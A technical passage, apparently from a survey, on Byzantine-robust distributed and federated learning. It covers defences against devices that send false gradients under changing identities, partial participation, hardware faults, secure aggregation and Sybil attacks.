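The estimate is 0 + 4 · (0.5 − 0) = 2. This overshoots the true gradient, as single estimates often do, but the average over the possible draws of J is more accurate. If the server never goes beyond J = 2, the medians in the table give an estimate of 2 when J = 2 and 0 for any other draw. The average is 2/4 = 0.5, which is the median for batches of four.

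### Why the bias is small and the cost modest

The same cancellation happens at every level. The server draws level j with probability 1/2^j and multiplies the difference by 2^j, so on average each difference counts once:

R(1) + [R(2) − R(1)] + [R(4) − R(2)] + …

Everything cancels except the result for the largest batch. For T = 10,000, that batch has 8,192 gradients, which reduces the bias that attackers can hide in the noise by a factor of about 90.

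A similar calculation gives the average number of gradients. Level j occurs with probability 1/2^j and requires 2^j gradients, so it adds one gradient per round to the average. With thirteen levels, a device computes about 13 gradients per round on average. The earlier figure of about 20 applies if devices draw separate samples for each of the three batches. The server still has to wait during the rare rounds that require thousands of gradients.

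Multilevel Monte Carlo makes the update noisier. Each level adds about the same amount to the variance, which therefore grows with log T. *Beyond Communication Overhead* (2025), which applies the technique to the bias from compressed messages, describes it as turning bias into variance. This trade is worthwhile in SGD because the added noise averages out over many steps, while the bias would persist.

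### The fail-safe filter

If identities change only between rounds, the server does not need the filter in step 5. That filter protects against changes within a round, when an attacker can corrupt the averages of most devices without ever controlling a majority of them at once.

Suppose that three of ten devices are Byzantine at any moment and J = 3, so each device computes eight gradients. During the last four, the attacker moves twice and inserts one false gradient of −800 on each of nine devices. This lowers their averages over all eight gradients by about 100 but doesn't affect their averages over the first four. No robust rule can correct nine wrong messages out of ten. The server then multiplies the difference between the eight-gradient and four-gradient results by 8, so the attack shifts the update by about −800.

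The filter accepts the difference only if its length is at most a constant times V/√(2^J), where V is the furthest an honest gradient can be from the true one. Averages of honest gradients get closer together at this rate as batches grow. If identities stay the same during a round, the chance that the filter wrongly rejects the difference is at most 1/(2nT). With 25 devices, the chance of any such mistake over the entire run is at most 2 percent.

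The threshold is very loose. For the five devices in the table and T = 10,000, the formula gives about 150 at J = 2 with the median's proven constant, although no honest gradient is more than 3 away from the true one. The filter limits an otherwise unlimited error, but the limit can be far above anything noise would produce.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let S be the number of rounds in which identities change partway through. Leaving out logarithms, Dorfman and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most on the order of

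V·√(LΔ(κ + 1/n)/T) + V²·(κ + 1/n)·S/T

Here Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and κ is the constant of the aggregation rule. The first term is close to the best known rate for fixed identities under a general robust rule. The second term comes from the identity changes and grows in proportion to S.

With T = 10,000 and all other constants set to 1, the first term is 0.01. Ten rounds in which identities change add 0.001, a hundred add 0.01, and a thousand add 0.1. Up to about √T such rounds therefore leave the order of the bound unchanged.

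The bound still goes to zero for any S that grows more slowly than T, but it can do so very slowly. If S is T^0.9, the second term is about 0.4 after 10,000 rounds and 0.25 after a million. If a fixed share of rounds contains a change, the second term does not go to zero.

These figures describe how the error scales, not how large it is. With the theorem's constants, 25 devices and 10,000 rounds, a single round in which identities change adds about 3V²(2κ + 1/n) to the bound. An operator could not use the bound to predict the outcome of a run of that length.

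The proof also assumes that the timing of the changes is unrelated to J. Devices have to know how many gradients to compute, so an attacker could save its changes for long rounds, where the server multiplies the difference most. For non-convex losses, this does not seem to change the order of the bound. For convex losses, a rough calculation suggests that √T well-chosen rounds could leave an error of order T^(−1/4), or 0.1 at T = 10,000, compared with the theorem's bound of 0.01.

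### The assumptions behind it

The devices must all draw from the same data distribution, because larger batches do not remove differences between devices' data. Dorfman and colleagues leave the case of differing distributions as an open problem and say that applying the method to it directly would give suboptimal bounds.

The noisy gradients must also stay within V of the true gradient, and the server must know V to set the filter. If only their variance is bounded, the proof covers only rounds in which no identities change partway through. The Byzantine fraction is assumed to be below one half and, for simplicity, the same in every round.

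A version that does not need to know α sets its learning rate from the lengths of all earlier updates. It tolerates fewer changes because a server that does not know α has to use a looser filter. The limit is on the order of √((α² + 1/n)·T), or about 22 rounds in 10,000 for 100 devices and α = 0.2, ignoring constants. Dorfman and colleagues ask whether adapting to unknown conditions always makes a method more vulnerable to changing identities. The learning rate is a form of long memory, since one very large update shortens every later step.

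### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dorfman and colleagues compared DynaBRO with plain SGD and with device momentum at ρ = 0.9 and 0.99. All methods used the same total number of gradient computations, so DynaBRO made several times fewer updates. The server capped J at 7 and did not use the filter. Identities changed only between rounds, so the tests did not cover the within-round changes that the theorem limits.

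In the MNIST experiment, eight of the 17 devices were Byzantine, and a new set of eight was chosen at random every K rounds. After one change, about twelve devices on average have been Byzantine in at least one of the two periods, so most momenta contain false gradients. The table shows how much weight gradients from before the last change still have in the momentum at the end of a period.

| Rounds between changes (K) | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
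|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 37% |

The results match this pattern. When the attackers flipped signs and the server used the trimmed mean, momentum with ρ = 0.9 did well at K = 20, but with ρ = 0.99 it failed even at K = 100. When K was shorter than the memory, momentum did about as well as random guessing. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable at every K, though momentum with ρ = 0.9 was slightly better at K = 100. The paper gives these accuracies only as graphs.

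Momentum with ρ = 0.9, combined with the geometric median, did reasonably well against the variance attack even at K = 5. This attack relies on small errors, which probably have less lasting effect on a device than reversed gradients do.

The CIFAR-10 tests used 25 devices, with the coordinate-wise median as the aggregation rule. Attackers sent the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.1. Each device became Byzantine with probability p per round and remained Byzantine for D rounds.

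| p | D | Typical share of Byzantine devices | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | About a tenth | Momentum (ρ = 0.9), slightly |
| 0.01 | 50 | About a third | DynaBRO, clearly |
| 0.05 | 10 | About a third | DynaBRO, clearly |

The shares in the table follow from p and D. When a third of devices are Byzantine on average, they form a majority by chance in roughly one round in 25. No aggregation rule is reliable in such a round, but DynaBRO starts fresh in the next one, while momentum carries the damage forward. Results were similar when the number of Byzantine devices was capped at twelve, just under half.

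These tests do not separate the effect of changing identities from that of having more attackers, because the settings where DynaBRO won had about three times as many Byzantine devices as the one where it lost. The MNIST tests are better evidence of the effect of changing identities because the number of attackers was constant. In most of the tests, DynaBRO also started with five times the learning rate of the other methods. A higher rate may be reasonable for a method that makes fewer updates, but it complicates the comparison.

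### Switching schedules for testing a defence

A test with a single schedule can make almost any memory length look good. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) chose the Byzantine devices to do as much damage as possible but kept them the same throughout, so its test doesn't show how well a defense handles changing identities. The following schedules test different weaknesses.

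| Schedule | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same devices throughout | Whether the defence benefits from lasting identities |
| A new random set every K rounds, with K both below and above the length of memory | How often identities can change before memory does harm |
| Rotation among three groups, each for a third of the memory | Whether false gradients can build up on every device |
| A move halfway between two resets | Whether the defence depends on the timing of its windows |
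| Random failures that last D rounds | Recovery from a temporary Byzantine majority |
| Moves within a round, especially a long one | The fail-safe filter |

The Byzantine fraction should stay constant while K varies, so that any loss of accuracy is due only to the identity changes. It also makes sense to match the schedule to the defence, because K = 20 is a hard test for momentum with ρ = 0.99 but a mild one with ρ = 0.9.

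### Memory in later defences

Several later defences still depend on each device staying honest or Byzantine throughout training. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) aggregates device momentum, and its proof relies on each honest device's momentum being a weighted average of that device's past stochastic gradients. If the device had been Byzantine earlier, some of those gradients would be false and this step would fail. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) also assumes that the set of honest devices is fixed.

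*Weight for Robustness* (2025) describes learning from history as vital against Byzantine faults. DynaBRO is an exception, but that paper covers asynchronous training, in which devices send updates without waiting for each other. DynaBRO would be hard to use there because it compares averages that all devices computed at the same model.

A defence can also keep a short record and let devices regain trust. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks how each device's reported training loss develops, gives suspicious devices less weight without excluding them, and restores trust once their losses are stable. This suits devices that fail and recover, but it offers little protection against a fully Byzantine device, which can send a false update along with a plausible loss.

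## Training when only some devices take part in each round

In federated learning, the server usually contacts only a random sample of devices in each round, because there may be millions of them and many are offline. So the attackers in the sample change from round to round, even if the same devices are Byzantine throughout training. If 20 of 100 devices are Byzantine and the server samples ten per round, two attackers take part on average, but some rounds have none and a few have six or more.

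For a memoryless rule, partial participation is much like random identities. A server that keeps records has an advantage, because a device keeps its name and identity between appearances. If device 17 is Byzantine in round 3, it is still Byzantine when it returns in round 40. The error floor for random identities therefore does not apply to every algorithm in this setting, since its proof assumes that names carry no information.

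### How often attackers dominate a sample

In the example with 100 devices, at least half of the ten sampled devices are Byzantine in about 2.5 percent of rounds. The table shows how this risk depends on sample size.

| Devices in the sample | Rounds with at least half Byzantine | Expected number in 1,000 rounds | Chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 53 | Practically 100% |
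| 10 | 2.5% | 25 | Practically 100% |
| 20 | 0.065% | 0.65 | 48% |
| 30 | 0.0004% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| More than 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At very small sizes, adding a device can raise the risk. It is 20 percent with one device and 36 percent with two, because a single attacker makes up half of a pair.

The guarantee can also fail when most messages are honest. If the server uses the trimmed mean with q = 3 on ten messages, it fails whenever four or more are false, which happens in 11 percent of rounds.

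### Why one bad round can ruin the model

Suppose six of the ten sampled devices are attackers, and all six send −1,000,000. The median is then −1,000,000, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the model moves by 100,000. An aggregation rule that uses only the current round's messages cannot prevent this, because the same ten messages could have come from six honest devices and four attackers.

Attackers can also wait for such a round. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) introduces a shift-back attack, in which Byzantine devices behave honestly until they form a majority of the sampled devices, then push the model back towards its starting point. The test had 15 honest and five Byzantine devices, with four sampled per round. At least three of the four are Byzantine about once in 31 rounds, so the attackers can repeatedly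 undo training progress.

Sampling very few devices causes further problems. In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) sampled two of 20 devices per round while six of the 20 sent reversed gradients. Their median returned the smaller of the two values in every entry, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10 percent, no better than guessing, for all 20 rounds. Krum selected a corrupted message by round 7, after which none of the model's 545,098 parameters was finite.

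A server can limit the damage by shortening any message that exceeds a maximum length. With the loss ½(x − 4)² and a maximum of 10, attackers who control 2.5 percent of rounds can still move the point where training settles by about 0.26. A lower maximum reduces this error but slows training early on, when honest gradients are long.

### Drawing a larger sample

The simplest remedy is to sample enough devices that a bad round is unlikely to occur in the whole run. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove that the following sample size is sufficient, apart from rounding up and adding two:

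2·ln(4T/ε) / ln(1/(4α(1 − α)))

Here T is the number of rounds and ε is the accepted probability of at least one bad round. For 1,000 rounds, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 60 devices. This number does not depend on the total number of devices, so 60 would also be enough for a million phones. Training for ten times as many rounds adds only about ten devices. With 100 devices in total, the formula gives more than needed, since the table above shows that 30 are enough.

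In a test with 150 devices, 30 of them Byzantine, 500-round training runs failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 devices per round. The formula gives a minimum of 57 devices per round.

Sampling also forces the server to prepare for a higher Byzantine fraction. In another test, 15 of 150 devices were Byzantine and the server sampled 26 per round. Allouah and colleagues set the rule to tolerate q = 11 attackers, or 42 percent of the sample, although only 10 percent of all devices were Byzantine. With this setting, a trimmed mean keeps only four of the 26 values for each entry. Its squared error is bounded by 2.75 times the honest messages' average squared deviation, compared with 0.125 times if all 150 devices take part and q is 15. A direct count suggests that q = 9 would have kept the risk of sampling more than q attackers in any of 500 rounds below 1 percent, and lowered the factor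 to about 1.1.

This approach leaves an error floor from both noise and heterogeneity. If each device takes K training steps on its own data before replying, the part due to noise falls roughly in proportion to 1/K. This doesn't require the server to have records from earlier rounds, so it suits devices that rarely return.

### Clipping gradient differences

Malinovsky and colleagues accept that some rounds will have a Byzantine majority and limit what it can do. Their method keeps a running estimate g of the gradient and works like this:

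1. In most rounds, the server samples a few devices. Each computes its gradient at the new model and at the previous one, using the same batch of data, and sends the difference.
2. The server shortens any difference that is longer than 2L times the distance the model has just moved, where L limits how quickly a gradient can change.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the shortened differences and adds the result to g.
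4. In rare rounds, which the server picks at random, a larger sample of devices computes gradients on all their data. The robust rule's output then replaces g.
5. The server takes a step with g.

Suppose the loss is ½(x − 4)², so that L is 1, and the model has just moved from 5 to 4.9. The honest difference is −0.1, which takes g from 1 to 0.9. The limit is 0.2, so even if all ten sampled devices are Byzantine, they can only move g to a value between 0.8 and 1.2. The limit shrinks as the model's steps get shorter.

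The large samples in step 4 still need an honest majority. With 20 attackers among 100 devices, that takes more than 40 devices. An earlier method by Data and Diggavi needs large samples in every round, with at least three times as many participants as there are attackers.

When devices have the same data, the average squared gradient goes to zero at a rate of 1/T, even if the server samples one device at a time. When their data differ, it falls only to a floor above zero. Allouah and colleagues object that this floor is inversely proportional to the probability of a large round, and that this probability can be very small when devices hold a lot of data.

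The theorem also requires a very small learning rate. In the example with ten of 100 devices, one large round in ten and a rule that tolerates 40 percent attackers, the rate must be more than 200 times smaller than 1/L. The Byzantine-majority rounds account for little of this reduction, most of which comes from other constants in the proof.

Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with the 20 devices described above, all of which had the full dataset. Under the shift-back attack, the clipped version converged to the exact solution, while the version without clipping stayed near its starting point. Clipping also helped when they trained a neural network on MNIST with different data on each device. For that test, they replaced the original method's way of reducing noise, which works poorly on neural networks, with device momentum, and clipped the momentum's distance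 from the previous update. They have no proof for this variant, and they report the results only as graphs.

### Keeping the momentum of absent devices

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) proposes DeMoA, a method that avoids Byzantine majorities by storing the last momentum of every device on the server and applying the robust rule to all of them, including those of devices not sampled in the current round. Suppose that 20 of 100 devices are Byzantine. Even if six of the ten devices sampled in a round are Byzantine, the rule still receives 100 momentums, of which only 20 are false.

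Each device takes part with probability p. With *a* as the momentum parameter, the update is

- mᵢ(t) = (1 − ap)·mᵢ(t−1) + a·gᵢ(t) if device i takes part
- mᵢ(t) = (1 − ap)·mᵢ(t−1) if it is absent

When a device takes part in a round, it adds a fraction a of its new gradient to its stored momentum. If a = 0.1 and each device takes part with probability p = 0.1, a device adds an average of 1 percent of a gradient per round. Every stored momentum also shrinks by 1 percent per round, whether or not its device takes part. Otsuka and colleagues show that shrinking all momenta equally makes them less noisy than leaving those of absent devices unchanged.

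The theorem's bound has a floor proportional to αζ², where ζ² measures heterogeneity, and this floor does not grow as participation falls. The terms that vanish with training depend on pT, the participation rate times the number of rounds, instead of T alone. At 10 percent participation, the server therefore needs about ten times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

The theorem requires every device to take part in the first round, which is unrealistic for phones. It also limits the Byzantine fraction. With *a* = 1, *p* = 0.1 and a constant of 10 for the aggregation rule, which Otsuka and colleagues use as an example, the limit is about one device in 540. The limit is higher in long runs, because the theorem then sets *a* to a smaller value. At *a* = 0.01, it is about 18 percent if the devices' data do not differ too much.

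In the experiments, five of the 25 devices were attackers. On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.1, an average of 2.5 devices took part per round, and attackers outnumbered honest participants in about 7 percent of rounds. Methods that applied centred clipping only to the sampled devices collapsed in the first pass over the data. DeMoA remained stable against five attacks and usually reached the highest accuracy, ahead of the momentum version of clipped differences, but it performed poorly with some other aggregation rules. The paper gives these accuracies only as graphs and includes no attack designed to exploit the stored momenta.

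Such an attack could happen if identities can change. Suppose an attacker can control any 20 of 100 devices and learns which ten are in the sample before choosing. It can corrupt all ten in every round, and after seven rounds more than half of the stored momenta are false. Clipped differences seem safer in this case, because they can tolerate ordinary rounds in which every sampled device is Byzantine, and 20 attackers are still a minority in the large rounds.

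Storing a momentum vector for every device also takes a lot of memory. For a model with ten million parameters, each vector takes about 40 megabytes, so the vectors for a million phones would take 40 terabytes.

### Stored updates with a new aggregation rule

Saranraj and colleagues propose SWB-DM, which combines storage on the server with a new rule called SWB. The server stores each device's latest trained model, not its momentum. Under SWB, it randomly rotates pieces of each message, sorts the values, takes a trimmed mean at each rank and restores the original order using the closest message. Saranraj and colleagues describe the last step as a heuristic without a guarantee.

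Each experiment was a ten-round training run of a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 devices, and there were 448 combinations of method, attack, Byzantine fraction, participation and random seed. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent. For runs with attackers, these are averages over five attacks. FLTrust compares each message with an update the server computes on its own clean data.

| Method | 10 of 20 sampled, no attackers | 10 of 20 sampled, 30% Byzantine | 2 of 20 sampled, no attackers | 2 of 20 sampled, 30% Byzantine |
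|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.8 | 38.9 | 53.0 | 39.7 |
| Median | 61.8 | 32.9 | 41.2 | 21.1 |
| FLTrust | 58.5 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| SWB without storage | 60.6 | 31.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| SWB-DM | 52.2 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 14.5 |

SWB-DM was the worst method when only two of the 20 devices took part in each round. After ten rounds, about seven devices have never been sampled, so their stored entries contain nothing useful. Fifteen more rounds raised SWB-DM's accuracy by 15 points on average at this participation rate, which would still leave it below the plain average's accuracy after ten rounds.

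In a larger run with 500 devices, 50 per round and no attackers, SWB-DM reached 17.2 percent after 40 rounds, while storage with an ordinary median reached 20.6 percent. The plain average reached 30.3 percent after 10 rounds.

These results are good evidence that storage is slow to start, since all 64 of SWB-DM's CIFAR-10 combinations improved with more rounds. They are weak evidence of how well it works later, because the runs are short and use only two random seeds. The main comparison also does not test storage with a simpler rule, so it cannot separate the effect of storage from that of SWB. FLTrust was the only method that never fell to chance level in the 64 combinations. Like ByGARS, it needs clean data but not an honest majority.

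### When devices decide whether to take part

Devices may also drop in and out on their own, for example when a satellite passes out of range. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often this breaks the assumptions of a robust rule. With 200 devices, 15 percent of them Byzantine and each with a 2 percent chance of taking part, they find that the assumptions fail in over 21 percent of rounds.

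Recalculating from their formula gives 21.1 percent, but the figure depends on the threshold. They count any round in which at least a third of the participants are Byzantine, including rounds with one attacker among three devices, which a median can tolerate. At least half of the participants are Byzantine in 9.6 percent of rounds, and more than half in 3.4 percent.

Maric and Abbas also simulated two remedies at 3 percent participation. Skipping every round with fewer than eight participants lowered the error but slowed training, because only about a quarter of rounds had enough participants. Collecting messages over several rounds until there were eight restored most of the speed. Their conclusion that the minimum of eight eliminates poisoning is too strong, because when exactly eight devices reply, at least half are still Byzantine in about 2 percent of cases.

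The simulation results may be unreliable. The simulations are small, and the paper reports an exposure of about 21 percent at 3 percent participation, where its own formula gives 16 percent. The text also contains leftover citation markers, and the reference list names the wrong co-authors for the paper on clipped differences. The exposure formula is standard probability and does not depend on the simulations.

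The formula assumes that honest and Byzantine devices are equally likely to take part. If the 30 attackers take part six times as often as the 170 honest devices, they make up 51 percent of participants on average. Larger samples do not solve this problem. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the influence of devices that appear unusually often, which again requires each device to keep the same identity across rounds.

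### How participation slows down the evidence

In the earlier example, a Byzantine device's sum stands out by five standard deviations after 100 gradients. Collecting that many takes 100 rounds with full participation, about 1,000 if the device takes part in 10 percent of rounds, and about 5,000 if it takes part in 2 percent. In a run of 1,000 rounds, a device with 2 percent participation sends about 20 gradients, and its sum stands out by only 2.2 standard deviations.

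Partial participation also slows the attacker, since it still sends about 100 false gradients before the server can identify it. The attacker is not slowed if the server stores messages, because a false message then affects every round until the device returns.

The server also has to compare devices differently. With full participation, all honest devices' sums cover the same models, but two sampled devices may have computed their gradients at different stages of training. The server can instead record how far each gradient lies from the median of its own round. In a round with a Byzantine majority, that median is wrong, so honest devices seem to deviate. If the server samples ten of 100 devices and 20 of the 100 are Byzantine, at least half of the sample is Byzantine in about 1.5 percent of the rounds an honest device takes part in. Limiting how much any one round can add to a device's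 record would keep one such round from getting an honest device banned.

A device's record spread over 5,000 rounds is also more likely to include a switch between honest and attacking behavior. Someone may have repaired the device or taken it over between two appearances, and because appearances are 50 rounds apart on average, the server may not detect the change for a long time.

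## Finding out whether identities persist, and making them persist

A device's record is useful only if the identifier on it still refers to the same machine, in the same condition. This is mostly true in a data centre, where every machine has a serial number. It is less certain for phones, and may not be true at all in a project that anyone on the internet can join.

### Defective chips in data centres

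Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without an error message, is the data-centre fault that most resembles a Byzantine device. In 2024, Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training a large language model, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini (both cited in Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), training works chips hard enough to activate defects that factory tests would probably miss.

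Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, much higher than the rate of errors from cosmic rays. A cluster of 16,000 chips would then have about 16 defective ones. The difference matters for the choice of threat model because a defect stays with its chip, whereas cosmic rays can strike any chip in any round and so are a natural example of random identities.

A defective chip may fail only some of the time. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor that miscalculated powers, but only for particular values. The machine's logs did not record the error, but engineers eventually wrote a 60-line program that reproduced it reliably.

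Ma and colleagues studied 15 computers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each one and on a healthy partner, so that any difference had to come from the defect. In one type of calculation, about 3 percent of values were wrong on the worst computer, and none were wrong on several others. On some computers the errors came in bursts, with none for most of the training time. In a second experiment, the worst error in any computer's gradient was about 5 percent of the gradient's length. Some of the 15 had passed the tests at first and failed only after use in training.

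Fixed identities are therefore a good first approximation, since a fixed Byzantine device may send correct gradients most of the time. But the set of Byzantine devices grows as chips wear out and shrinks as operators remove them. Evidence from gradients alone would be weak, because a 5 percent error can easily disappear in the noise and a record of 100 rounds may not include a burst of errors.

### How operators find the faulty machine

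Operators instead repeat calculations whose results should be identical. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each device. Google repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of these repeats revealed hardware corruption, which amounts to about one step in 6,700. The system usually identified and excluded a faulty chip within a few minutes, whereas earlier searches could take many hours. Most alarms were false, but a false alarm requires repeating only one step.

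If each chip repeats its own work, this check catches intermittent errors but not a chip that makes the same mistake both times, like the processor that miscalculated powers. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google's later Ironwood chips partly address this by randomly selecting operations during normal use and repeating them on a different part of the same chip's vector unit, in otherwise idle time slots. This has found defective units that all other screening missed. Google removes these units at once and repairs them later. A repaired unit should start with a new record, even if its serial number is unchanged.

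ByteDance searches for faulty machines by repeating the training job on small groups. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, give an example with 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23:

1. The operator divides the machines into six groups of four consecutive numbers and runs the job on each group. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails.
2. The operator regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six and runs the job again. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.
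3. Machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups, so the operator removes it.

Two faulty machines could leave four suspects, but Wan and colleagues report that an incident typically involves only one faulty machine. The method also works only if the fault appears in both runs. In one case the fault was so erratic that engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible.

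Standard tests are not a reliable substitute. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70 percent of the faults at ByteDance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that common synthetic tests miss over 60 percent of defective devices.

Removing healthy machines by mistake does little harm in this setting. When a job hangs, ByteDance may remove a whole group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty, because this is quicker than finding the exact cause.

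For accidental faults in a data centre, repeating work and removing faulty machines seems better than using a robust aggregation rule in every round. Repeating 0.25 percent of steps takes much less computation than having three devices compute every gradient. But a small error may never look suspicious enough to trigger a repeat. Malicious firmware could also behave correctly whenever it recognises a repeat, so defending against a deliberate attacker requires checks on other machines, which the server should choose at random and without warning.

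### Phones and secure aggregation

In federated learning, a phone may return under a new identifier, for example after its owner reinstalls the app. Even if the identifier stays the same, the server may not be able to keep a useful record, because many systems are designed to hide individual messages.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the devices' messages but not the messages themselves. Suppose devices A, B and C want to send 1, 1 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts.

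| Device | True message | Shared with A or B | Shared with B or C | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +40 (with B) | +15 (with C) | 56 |
| B | 1 | −40 (with A) | +22 (with C) | −17 |
| C | 7 | −15 (with A) | −22 (with B) | −30 |

The three messages add up to 9, the true sum, but the server cannot tell that C's value was unusual. Real systems draw the secret numbers from such a large range that the server learns nothing from a single masked message. They also draw new numbers every round, so comparing a device's masked messages over time does not help either.

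This protects people whose data someone might otherwise reconstruct from their gradients. It also removes the evidence that methods such as SafeguardSGD need and leaves the server with a plain sum, which a single attacker can set to any value.

The server could form small groups, use secure aggregation within each one, and apply a robust rule to the group sums. But with 20 Byzantine devices out of 100, only about a tenth of random groups of ten contain no attacker. The share is about half for groups of three and 64 percent for pairs. Groups small enough for the robust rule to work therefore hide very little about each device's update. The tradeoff between privacy and robustness is milder when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 devices, nine out of ten groups of ten contain no attacker.

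Reshuffling the groups every round would let the server collect some evidence about individual devices. It could add each group's sum to the record of every member and look for devices whose groups' sums often deviate. This is slow, because each sum also contains the noise of nine other devices. In the earlier example, a constant error of 0.5 stood out by five standard deviations after 100 rounds. With 20 attackers among 100 devices in reshuffled groups of ten, reaching five standard deviations takes about 1,250 rounds.

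Another option is to keep the history on the device. Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation. The server needs only the sum of the clipped differences, so each device could compute its own momentum, clip it and send it in masked form. But a Byzantine device could skip the clipping and the server would not detect this, so a secure version would need a cryptographic proof that each masked message is within the limit.

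### When a banned attacker can return under a new name

In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers under many names. If no authority checks identities, the attacker can use any number of them. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) credits John Douceur with first describing the attack, in a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer systems.

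The attack raises the Byzantine fraction, because aggregation rules count each name as a separate participant. If ten honest devices take part, an attacker with ten names controls half of the participants. The attack also makes bans temporary. If the server needs 100 rounds to catch an attacker who can create new names freely, the attacker can continue indefinitely by switching names every 100 rounds.

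Making newcomers wait before their messages count is a weak remedy. Suppose a new identity must behave well for 100 rounds, and an attacker can then use it to send false gradients for 100 rounds before the server bans it. The attacker can still send false gradients all the time by preparing one identity while using another. The server also ignores every honest newcomer's messages for 100 rounds.

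Open training over the internet is the most exposed setting, because the organiser wants strangers to join and often can't check who they are. The organiser can still check their work. Suppose the server recomputes one message in twenty, chosen at random, and bans any name that sent a false one. An attacker then gets about 19 false messages through per name, on average. If names are free, the attacker can continue indefinitely under new ones. If each name requires a deposit, which is forfeited when a false message is caught, the attacker loses one deposit for about every 19 false messages that get through.

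A deposit therefore makes the attack cost money but does not prevent it. A wealthy attacker may be willing to pay, and a single large false message can ruin a model, so the server still needs a robust aggregation rule or must check messages before using them. Until new identities are expensive, it is safest to assume that the attacker can choose new ones in every round.

### Registering participants beforehand

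Karimireddy and colleagues argue that simple measures, such as registering all participants beforehand and perhaps checking their identification, can prevent impersonation and Sybil attacks.

Registration with careful checks of applications stops an attacker from inventing names, but it does not ensure that the same devices stay Byzantine. An attacker who steals a registered device's secret key can send messages in its name, and malware can take over a device that was honest when it registered. If the attacker can do this repeatedly, the Byzantine set changes within the same list of participants.

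Once devices are registered, an attacker can move to a new identity only by stealing another key or breaking into another real device. How hard this is depends on the system. If every device holds its key in separate, tamper-resistant hardware, the set of attacking devices is likely to change slowly. If one administrator's password opens all of them, an attacker could switch devices in every round.

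### A test with hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues propose a system for hospitals, first published in February 2026, in which only participants with a verified identity can contribute. It works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a licensing board, checks a hospital's documents and signs a digital credential with an expiry date. The credential is tied to the hospital's own secret key.
2. A program on a blockchain, called the registry, adds the hospital to its list of authorised senders.
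3. In each round, the hospital trains the model, sends the update to the server and uses its key to send a digital fingerprint of the update to the registry.
4. The server uses only updates that match a fingerprint the registry has accepted.

The issuer can revoke a hospital's credential, after which the registry rejects all submissions from that hospital. In the tests, resending the old credential did not undo a revocation, so a hospital stays banned until the issuer gives it a new credential.

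Tertulino and colleagues measured the effect on training by dividing 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and training a model to predict which patients died in hospital. Sybils joined from round 10 and trained on real records with the labels reversed. The table gives the model's AUC after 50 rounds. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, and random guessing would give 0.5.

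| Defence | Five Sybils | Ten Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median and Krum worked well against five Sybils but failed against ten, when half of the participants were attackers. FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of participants whose accumulated updates are too similar, worked against these Sybils because they all pursued the same goal. In another test, five Sybils sent random vectors with some independent noise in each, so their updates were less similar to each other than the honest hospitals' updates were. FoolsGold gave the Sybils all the weight by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

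The registry rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted during training. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, so the result shows that the software works, not that the approach is secure against every attack. The design assumes an honest issuer and a server that follows the rules. An issuer that gives credentials to fictitious hospitals would let the Sybils back in.

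The identity check also does not protect against a real hospital that misbehaves. With plain averaging, the mean AUC over three runs fell to 0.746 when the largest hospital reversed its labels, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. Using the median after the identity check kept it at 0.89 in both cases. The tests cover only one or two such hospitals, each acting on its own data.

A stolen key would probably cause the same problem. The registry rejected a copied credential because the sender did not have the matching key. Tertulino and colleagues did not test an attacker who also has the key. Such an attacker would pass every check until the credential expired or someone noticed the theft and revoked it.

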